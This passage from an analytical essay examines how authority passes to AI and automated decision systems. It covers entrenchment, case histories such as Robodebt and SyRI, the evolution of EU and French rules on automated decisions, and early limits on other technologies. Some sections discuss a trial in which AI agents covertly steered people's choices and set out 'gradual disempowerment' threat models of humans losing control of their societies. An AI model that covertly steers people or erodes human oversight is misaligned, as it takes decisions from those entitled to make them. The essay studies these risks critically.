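This mechanism depends heavily on who is delegating. A public benefits office has no competitors, because disabled people can't take their claims elsewhere. The finance ministry may push the office to save money, but the office won't go out of business if it refuses. Private health insurers do compete, and one that paid doctors to review every refused claim might have to charge more than the others. A law that binds all insurers solves most of that problem, because no insurer has to act first. Countries would need an agreement to achieve the same thing, and each would worry that the others were cheating.

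### People who defend the arrangement

Some users of an AI will defend its authority. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI, from booking travel to medical advice. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. The survey did not follow people over time, so this may only mean that people who are enthusiastic about AI try it first. Many respondents also wanted AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say, so people who are used to AI's help do not necessarily support giving it authority.

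Companies that supply AI have obvious reasons to oppose taking authority back from it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Governments can also come to oppose taking authority back once they have budgeted for the savings.

Some opposition to withdrawing AI authority is well founded rather than merely self-interested. A claimant who gets a decision in a day has good reason to oppose going back to a six-month wait. The arrangement is then hard to withdraw partly because it works, so not every such case is a trap.

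### Officials who no longer feel responsible

An official who signs the refusals an AI recommends may come to see them as the system's decisions. That official has little reason to look for errors and may not want the power to decide back, because they would then be blamed for the decisions.

The evidence that people feel less responsible when they rely on AI is indirect. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers covertly assigned AI agents to favour particular options, and the human participants chose those options 86% of the time. The trial shows how strongly an AI can steer a choice that formally belongs to a person, but it didn't measure whether participants felt responsible for their choices. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible, but they did not test this.

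An office could at least test whether its officials are still making the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the AI's real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones officials reject. American airports do something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If officials approve nine out of ten absurd refusals, the office has delegated the decision to the AI, even if its rules require a person to decide.

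### Can people lose influence without deciding to?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies through many such changes, without an AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

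If AI does most of the work, a government can raise its revenue from AI companies and has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. People could still vote and boycott, but with less effect. Each step, such as a faster benefits office or a cheaper army, might be reasonable by itself. The steps would also reinforce one another, because companies that gained economic power could use it to shape the laws that might have limited them. According to the paper, the result could be effectively irreversible.

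*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which institutions treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to AI, people's abilities decline, and eventually people can no longer contest the machines' decisions. Most of the colonoscopy studies found no decline in ability, which is a reason to doubt that each step automatically leads to the next.

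In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also go on strike, form movements and react against technologies they dislike, so the path may branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of steady decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that AI may weaken its usual tools, such as strikes, which achieve little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

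Another critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerged, and denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. The critic argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that reliably shared their aims might serve them better. One of the paper's authors answered part of this in a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, arguing that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to stop an arms race, because each side could still gain by making threats or commitments first. The author was uncertain, and thought the outcome depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

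Neither side can settle this with present evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* usefully distinguishes AI taking over a task from the permanent loss of any means to revise the arrangement, and places the danger in the latter. Examining what happened when governments tried to take decisions back could help show how close that loss is.

### Three systems that governments withdrew

In 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams, the English exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The model relied on each school's past results and on teachers' rankings of their pupils. When the grades came out on 13 August, about 39% were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested in the streets, and four days later, on 17 August, the government gave everyone the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

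The government could act this quickly because it already had the teachers' grades and hundreds of thousands of families had discovered the problem on the same morning. But the reversal raised the share of A and A* grades to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for many more qualified applicants. Grades did not return to near their old level until 2023.

The Dutch system SyRI lasted much longer but had less power. From 2014, public bodies could use it to combine tax, benefits, housing and other records and flag people for fraud investigations. Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal. Ending SyRI's use caused little disruption because officials had run only a handful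 of projects and investigators still used other methods. Withdrawal took almost six years partly because people did not know that SyRI had flagged them, so few could complain.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare department took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. People with irregular work could then appear to have been overpaid, and had to prove otherwise or repay the money. Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

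The problems were public by early 2017. Tribunal members ruled against debts of this kind, but because the department did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished and did not help other people with similar debts. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation came to about A$1.8 billion, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began.

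Stopping Robodebt was easy, because the department only had to stop raising debts in this way. Undoing what the scheme had already done was much harder, and some of the harm could not be repaired. The Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The exam model and SyRI had hardly become entrenched, but Robodebt handled a high volume of cases, ministers were counting on its savings, and officials defended it. It survived for years after its faults were known. These cases fit the account of entrenchment fairly well, though three cases cannot prove a pattern. In all three, the government could also return to its earlier methods because it still had the teachers, the investigators or the people who checked debts.

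These cases are only partly encouraging. All three systems were unlawful or plainly unfair, and none of the cases shows a government taking a decision back from a machine that was usually right. A list of withdrawn systems also leaves out any that officials wanted to withdraw but could not.

### Is there time to react?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that societies will usually have time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that new AI methods can appear suddenly but organisations take decades to reorganise around them. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

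"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are serious. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer models are harder to test. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests it got credit for cases that doctors had already caught.

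The 2026 evidence is mixed. At Anthropic, AI's share of research work rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, which is very fast. But AI companies are unusual, since their staff build the tools and need no regulator's permission to use them internally. They have also kept the most consequential decisions for people, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Public benefits programs seem to be adopting AI more slowly than the software industry, but the change doesn't look like it will take decades. VA officials still promise that automation will not deny a claim, while Medicare's AI trial already covers six states.

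A bigger weakness is that the essay tracks how quickly new methods spread, but authority can also pass to machines that use old ones. Robodebt used simple averaging, and the exam model used ordinary statistics. The old techniques in those 50 uses were already helping to decide what happened to people. Once an office has let a simple formula refuse claims, replacing the formula with a modern AI may look like a software update, and nobody has to ask again whether a machine should have that power.

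Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. This shows that regulators can restrain a fast system after it goes wrong, but people did not take the decisions back, because the machines start trading again when the pause ends.

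Slow adoption gives a benefits office time only if the office keeps people who can decide claims without the AI. It could check this by switching the AI off for one week a year and having examiners decide the claims from the raw files. Claimants would wait a little longer that week, but the office would learn how many claims its staff could still handle and how many they got wrong.

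## What happened to a limit written before the technology existed?

The governments that withdrew SyRI, Robodebt and the English exam model acted only once the systems were in use. France, by contrast, banned certain automated decisions about people in January 1978, when such decisions were still mostly a prediction. The European Union (EU) adopted a version of the French rule in 1995 and rewrote it in 2016. There are now nearly fifty years of evidence on how this early limit has worked over time.

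### The French ban of 1978

The ban grew out of a scandal over government files rather than automated decisions. In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have used a single identification number to link the files that public bodies held on each citizen. The outcry led to a data protection law. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, points out that such a law did not have to cover automated decisions. Early data laws in Germany, including the state of Hesse's, had left them out.

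The French government's draft of August 1976 barred courts and public administrations from making fully automated decisions. Parliament extended the ban to private bodies, such as banks and employers, and made it stricter for courts. Article 2 of the final law covered decisions that involved judging a person's behaviour. An office or a company could not base such a decision *solely* on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality, though a bank manager, for example, could read a computer's assessment of a customer before deciding. A court could not base its decision on such processing at all, so a judge could not take a computer's assessment even as advice.

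Senator Jacques Thyraud set out the reasons in a 1977 report on the bill. French lawmakers had heard about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They admitted that human decisions could be wrong too. They also worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody had to interpret the law.

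The lawmakers showed good foresight. As Djeffal notes, the recent debate about algorithms began largely with software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The lawmakers had no data on how accurately computers would judge people, but their argument about responsibility did not depend on it, because an official can avoid responsibility by deferring to an accurate machine as easily as to an inaccurate one.

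However, Article 2 was worded more narrowly than the concern behind it. Robodebt averaged people's incomes without describing anyone's personality, so the article would probably not have covered it. An office that refused a disability benefit on medical evidence could also have argued that it had not judged the claimant's behaviour.

### From a ban to a right with exceptions

Few countries copied France at first. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, left automated decisions out of its 1981 data protection treaty. Then in 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that every member state prohibit such decisions without exception.

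The Commission feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no way to influence the outcome. It also worried that software, and even "expert systems" (a kind of AI program popular at the time), would produce results with such an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" that human decision-makers would give them too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. The Commission described this as a possible future problem, so Europe too was legislating ahead of the technology.

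The European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, so it added exceptions, along with a right for people to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind a decision that went against them. Member governments reportedly disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. The Commission ruled out consent as an exception, which seems sensible because someone who urgently needs a loan may feel unable to refuse.

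The result was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on an automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. A company could still automate a decision when making or carrying out a contract, provided it granted the person's request or offered a safeguard, such as a chance to give their point of view. A government could authorise other automated decisions by law if it also protected the people affected.

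These exceptions covered much of what banks and insurers wanted to do. But under the directive, most countries needed a new law before a public office could automate this kind of decision, whereas previously they had needed a new law to prevent it.

The EU did not change the rule for almost twenty years. When it began to replace the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Parliament tried to make the rule much stricter. Its 2014 text covered profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour. It would have prohibited profiling with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required a human to assess the case and explain the decision. For companies and offices, this went further than the French law of 1978.

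The negotiators dropped "predominantly". Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

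By then, the Commission had changed its mind about the technology. According to Djeffal, it still saw risks but also wanted to avoid hampering useful services. Automated decisions had become an industry with customers, and a complete ban would have had drawbacks.

The rule went from no exceptions in 1978 to three in 2016, but it also came to cover more decisions. The GDPR dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate someone's personality, so a crude formula like Robodebt's could now fall under the rule. The GDPR also narrowed the contract exception, from decisions made in the course of a contract to decisions *necessary* for one.

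### France opens its offices to automation

In 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, enforced the old ban against the education ministry, which was allocating university places through a website called Admission Post-Bac. When too many people applied for a course that was not allowed to select by merit, an algorithm ranked them by criteria such as where they lived and how high they had placed the course on their list. CNIL ordered the ministry to stop making these decisions by algorithm alone. In 2018 the ministry moved to a new system, Parcoursup, in which university committees rank applicants, though many committees use software to help.

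In the same year, France gave up the general ban for public offices. The GDPR let member states authorise automated decisions by law, and a French act of June 2018 did so for administrative decisions about individuals, with several conditions. The office must tell people that it used an algorithm, and must understand the system well enough to explain to them, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The system may not use sensitive data. If a person appeals to the office, a machine alone cannot decide the appeal.

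A group of senators challenged the act before the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution. They argued that administrations would hand their power to algorithms that set their own rules. The Council upheld the act but ruled that an office may not rely exclusively on a system that can revise the rules it applies without the control and approval of whoever is responsible for it.

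This condition already looks a little dated. It suits a program that keeps learning from each case after an office installs it, but many current AI models do not change while they are in use. Their developers later release new versions, which an official could sign off on. Such a model might satisfy the Constitutional Council's condition even if nobody understood how it reached its decisions. The act's requirement for a detailed explanation is probably harder to meet, because it applies however the system learns.

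A French office still cannot let AI refuse a disability benefit on its own if the decision uses health data, as nearly all such decisions would. The ban on courts relying on automated personality assessments also survived the 2018 reform, in almost the same words as in 1978.

### When a score counts as a decision

The lawmakers of 1978 pictured a single organisation with a computer, but modern lending often involves two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and a bank uses it to decide on the loan. SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, and the bank could say that an employee had made the decision.

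Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this kind of argument in 2014, holding under the German version of the 1995 rule that a score was not an automated decision if a human still made the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view of Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the applicant's score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise escape the rule by splitting the work between them.

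The judgment also settled an argument over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. Djeffal had warned that if it were only a right, organisations might break the rule and hope nobody complained. The Court called it a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

So the old text could apply to an arrangement that its first authors had not described. But a court had to establish this, 45 years after the French law. The phrase "draws strongly" is also vague. If an examiner agrees with an AI's recommendation in 95% of claims, the examiner may be relying on it heavily, or the AI may be right that often.

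### Britain replaces the rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. Under the new rules, an organisation can generally automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The tighter limits now apply only where the decision uses sensitive data.

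This turns most of the prohibition into a right of appeal. A bank can let AI refuse a loan first and offer human review afterwards. An applicant who doesn't know the machine was wrong, or who has no energy left to argue, never gets that review. But applicants who are content with a quick answer no longer have to wait for an employee whose only job is to approve it.

The British act improves on the old text in one respect, by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement, so a token signature should not be enough to change that. With Parliament's approval, ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation. This lets them respond quickly if offices start using token reviews to evade the rule, but it also lets them lower the standard without a new act.

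### What did the EU change?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a "digital omnibus", a bill that amends several laws at once. Article 22 would list the cases in which an organisation may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An organisation relying on the contract exception could also automate a decision even if a human was able to make it.

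A law that allows something *only* in three cases still forbids it in all others, so the new form is less of a retreat than it sounds. The change to the contract exception matters more. If "necessary" means that the decision must be automated, a bank with capable loan officers has trouble justifying a fully automated refusal. If it means only that somebody or something must make the decision before there can be a contract, nearly every loan application qualifies. The second reading would bring the rule close to the 1995 version again.

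The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, seemed to reject the proposal. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By April the rejection was only partial. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the talks, confirms that the draft preserved the prohibition and the right. But it also describes a recital, a passage in the law's preamble, under which a company need not show that *only* a machine could have made the decision.

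The Council of the EU's draft negotiating position of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains the same easing. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". Governments had therefore kept the limit in the form that campaigners were defending while accepting much of the practical change.

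Ambassadors agreed the Council's final position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to agree on an earlier version. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes last-minute changes on trade secrets and the burden for small companies, but mentions none on automated decisions. The June compromise on Article 22 therefore probably survived.

None of this was law by late October. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, but Parliament had not adopted a position, so the two sides could not begin to negotiate. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) suggests that Parliament may resist any weakening, since a joint draft from two of its committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions.

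The table shows what the successive rules mean for a disability benefit and a bank loan.

| Rule | Can AI alone refuse a disability benefit? | Can AI alone refuse a loan? |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Unclear, since a medical refusal may not judge behaviour | Not solely on the basis of a personal profile |
| EU directive, 1995 | Only if a law allows it and adds safeguards | Yes, if the applicant has a safeguard such as a chance to respond |
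| GDPR, 2016 | Only under tight conditions, because the claim involves health data | Yes, if necessary for the contract or with explicit consent |
| France, since 2018 | No, if the decision uses health data | As under the GDPR |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Only under tight conditions, as under the GDPR | Usually, with a right to human intervention |
| EU Council draft, June 2026 | As under the GDPR | Yes, more easily, even if a human could have decided |

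The benefit has kept more protection than the loan, mainly because of the rules on health data. Those rules depend on how sensitive the information is, not how serious the decision is. An office that used only income records to refuse someone a housing benefit could face fewer restrictions, even though the refusal could leave that person homeless.

### Did the rule change what organisations did?

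The limit had an effect in some cases. CNIL's order helped end the fully automated allocation of university places. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. After the SCHUFA judgment, credit agencies and lenders had to reconsider how heavily lending decisions could rely on a score.

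But three of the best-known applications of the rule date from 2017 or later, when it was already about forty years old. Before then, the rule may have discouraged some companies from automating, and those decisions would not have produced court cases. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

In other cases the rule was in force but made little difference. Article 22 applied in England when Ofqual's model set A-level grades, but Ofqual maintained that the process involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. Ofqual's model was dropped because of protests, not because of Article 22. The Dutch court that ruled against SyRI relied on the right to private life instead of Article 22.

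Ofqual's defence shows that the word "solely" lets an organisation comply either by giving the machine less power or by adding a person to the process. Adding a person is usually easier, but if that person only endorses what the machine produced, nobody has taken the responsibility that the French lawmakers wanted to protect.

Djeffal reads Article 22 more hopefully. The article requires "measures to safeguard" people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and Djeffal takes this as a duty to design the whole system around them. The right measure would depend on the case. A claimant usually needs an explanation, but a tax office that explained how it picks returns for fraud checks would help people avoid the checks, so independent oversight might work better there. This is an attractive way to keep an old rule useful, but it relies heavily on the organisation that wants to automate,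 which has to judge for itself which interests matter and how well it has protected them.

### Has it survived because it was wise or because it was weak?

The case that the French lawmakers were wise rests on what they chose to regulate. They limited who or what could make a decision, and their successors could apply that limit to machines that nobody had imagined in 1978. They also understood that officials might defer to a computer and stop feeling responsible. That fear came up in 1977 and again in the early 1990s, and it is still one of the main arguments for human control.

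The rule has also spread. The Council of Europe's updated treaty gives people a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. Djeffal lists provisions on automated decisions in countries as different as Uruguay, Senegal, Switzerland and Azerbaijan. This is weaker evidence of support for the rule than it looks, because countries that want to exchange data easily with Europe have a reason to copy European law whether or not they approve of this part of it.

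The rule was arguably weak because it seldom stopped anyone from automating, since a human was usually available to sign the decision. When the rule did get in the way, lawmakers tended to write an exception. The 1995 directive let banks automate lending, and the 2018 act let French offices automate simple decisions, less than a year after CNIL had enforced the ban against a ministry.

The limit seems to have survived mostly because it was weak. A strict ban on automated lending would have come under heavy pressure long before 2018. But a weak rule can still be useful. When judges became worried about credit scores, they could tighten the existing rule by reinterpreting "decision" instead of waiting for a new law. Without Article 22, the applicant in the SCHUFA case would have needed some other legal ground.

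The history also complicates the Collingridge dilemma. The lawmakers of 1978 guessed poorly about the technology. They expected machines to judge personality, and they did not foresee one company scoring people for another. Their expectations about how officials would behave were much more accurate. Early lawmakers can therefore know some things well enough to act on, particularly facts about people and institutions that predate the technology.

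The requirement to keep a human involved did not account for organisations looking for the least human involvement that would count. The stricter rule for courts avoided this problem by keeping the machine's assessment from the judge altogether. But extending that approach to benefits offices would have deprived examiners of useful advice along with the bad.

The ban also caused little disruption in 1978, because few organisations had to stop doing anything. By the 1990s each restriction had opponents with a business to protect. This fits Collingridge's account and is a reason to act early. But those opponents also knew things the first lawmakers could not have known, such as how many customers preferred an instant answer to a human one, so some of the later exceptions were probably improvements.

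Lawmakers have revised Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, without much evidence on how it works. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note on the negotiations, records that many governments complained about the lack of an impact assessment for the Commission's proposal. A useful assessment of Article 22 would have compared how often humans and machines wrongly refuse people, and counted how often the human in the process changes the result. Those figures ought to exist by now, since rules on automated decisions are almost half a century old.

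Britain and the EU also show the effect of entrenchment in law. They started from the same text, but Britain could replace it with one act of Parliament, while the EU needs agreement between the European Parliament and a large majority of governments. A year after the Commission's proposal, the EU had not finished the process. The delay has given critics in the EU time to spot the change to the contract exception, but entrenchment would equally delay an attempt to close a loophole.

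France's rule for courts is the exception to the idea that only weak limits last. It is the strictest part of the 1978 law and has changed the least. That may be because people feel strongly that judges should decide cases themselves, or because French judges have had little use for automated personality assessments. The rule will face a more serious test if AI becomes good enough at predicting reoffending that judges or defendants start asking for it.

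## Have early limits on other technologies aged well?

The French rule of 1978 lasted partly because organisations could easily satisfy it, but a single law is weak evidence of how early limits usually fare. Lawmakers and scientists also set early limits on embryo research, genetic engineering and blinding lasers. Governments had an early chance to act on leaded petrol but did not take it. Four questions help to compare these cases: what people knew at the time, who wanted the activity, who could change the limit, and what happened afterwards.

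### Fourteen days for a human embryo

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, was born in 1978. Governments then had to decide how long scientists could keep such embryos alive for research. An American government ethics board proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979, a British committee recommended the same in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a researcher in Britain who breaks the limit can get ten years in prison. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* notes that almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the limit.

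The primitive streak, a groove that marks the start of the body's basic layout, appears around day 14, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the British committee, wrote in 2017 that if the limit had depended only on the stage of development, a researcher accused of breaking the law could have claimed that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, whereas "everyone can count up to 14". She conceded that a slightly different number would have done as well.

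The limit barely restricted scientists at first. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* that nobody could then keep a human embryo alive for more than five or six days. Supporters of the research could carry on as before, while people who opposed all embryo research gave up their hope of a complete ban. Matthews and colleagues also attribute the limit's survival to how carefully it was made. The American board held eleven hearings in nine cities, and the British discussed the committee's report for six years before Parliament passed the law. Both explanations are plausible, but a rule doesn't need much public support to survive while nobody is able to break it.

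The real test of the 14-day limit began in 2016, when one team in the United States and one in Britain grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The American team faced no legal limit if it used private money. In a 2025 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no published study that went past day 14, even in countries that might allow it. Technical difficulty may still explain some of this, though scientists have grown monkey embryos to about day 27. In a later briefing, the Council wrote that British researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not because the embryos would die anyway. The limit has held for the ten years since it began to matter, which is more impressive than its having held for the 26 years before.

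Scientists soon asked for more time. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, had listed research beyond 14 days as prohibited but removed it from that list in 2021, as The Hastings Center explains. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*, the society called for public discussion and said that a special review could allow longer experiments where they had broad public support and local law permitted them. One objection, in an essay published by the Royal Society of Canada, was that the stem cell society had dropped the rule before holding that discussion, and that the public might just as reasonably want a shorter limit. The complaint about the order of events seems fair, although the guidelines could not change any country's law.

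Official advice has moved the same way. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023) recommended a 28-day limit. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then recommended an extension as well, to 28 days according to the Progress Educational Trust's *PET in the news*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished a review and found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of their licence.

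None of this has changed the law in either country. The Dutch government wants a public dialogue first, expected in 2027 according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*. In Britain, only Parliament can change the limit. The HFEA asked the government to modernise the act in 2023, and Nuffield's director later complained in The House's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that ministers had still not formally replied.

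In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questions whether the 14-day limit was ever a moral constraint, since scientists accepted it when it restricted almost nothing and asked for an extension once it began to restrict their work. She adds that the public hears about the benefits of longer experiments from the people who want to do them. Warnock believed that even two or three more days could teach scientists a surprising amount, but she feared that asking for them would confirm her opponents' warning of a slippery slope and put the settlement at risk. She therefore wanted researchers to make full use of the 14 days first.

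Researchers can now get around the 14-day limit without breaking it, by growing structures from stem cells that imitate parts of an embryo. Some of these embryo models resemble an embryo of 18 to 21 days. The number of days in the limit is still clear, but lawmakers in 1990 had no reason to expect that "embryo" would become hard to define. The models fall outside Britain's rules. Australia treated them as embryos, which Nuffield says has effectively halted the research there. The Dutch lower house has passed a bill with a new definition that would cover only the more complete models.

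### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

The limits on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, restricted work already under way. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to pause certain experiments. They feared, for example, that genes for antibiotic resistance might get into dangerous bacteria, or cancer genes into harmless ones. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended matching the safety precautions for each experiment to its hypothetical risk (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

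In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab, and the NIH prohibited a few experiments.

Scientists badly wanted to do this research, and the first company built on it, Genentech, opened the same year. Most experiments could continue under precautions, so researchers could test whether their fears were justified. They found that the weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Mice given such bacteria engineered to carry the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself.

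Even so, relaxing the guidelines was difficult. The 1976 version had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The NIH had finally agreed on a revision by December 1978, as Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. After that it moved faster. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how the NIH exempted some types of experiment and cut duplicate reviews as scientists came to understand the risks better. The precautions probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

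The NIH could make these changes because Congress never passed a law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson insisted on guidelines because he worried that laws would be inflexible and based on fear rather than evidence. Scientists followed the guidelines out of professional duty and because they could lose their NIH funding. This worked well, but it let the agency that funded the research decide how safe it had to be, and some people were unhappy with that.

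Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, were among those unhappy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that the mayor held a hearing on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to treat the hazards as a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The universities are surely the main reason, but the strict rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

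*Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson's study of knowledge and control, raises the possibility that the scientists at Asilomar were simply lucky. They assessed the risk of recombinant DNA experiments and carried on, and nothing terrible happened, but they knew very little. After fifty years of such experiments, it is hard to believe that the ordinary ones were ever very dangerous, although that doesn't tell us whether the scientists had good enough reasons to carry on in 1975.

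### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armed forces were developing lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance, and in 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. In October 1995 governments added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they now also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol bans using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have joined it, and no army has routinely used such weapons in war.

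Governments knew much more about laser weapons than about the technologies in the other early cases. Eye doctors knew what a laser does to the retina and that they could not repair the damage. The only uncertainty was how widely armies would use the weapons.

Few people had much to lose from the protocol, either. Armies can disable soldiers in many other ways, and it let them keep the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. It exempts blinding as a side effect of legitimate use and does not prohibit "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. An army can therefore own a laser strong enough to damage eyes if it did not design the laser for that purpose, and outsiders would struggle to check its intended purpose.

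The protocol has held, but nobody has tried very hard to break or change it. In practice, changing it would require all its members to agree. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995, which suggests that the campaign for a ban had some effect, though armies might have lost interest anyway.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale two years later, although lead was well known to be poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the additive, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. Its makers suspended sales in 1925. Public health experts, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public.

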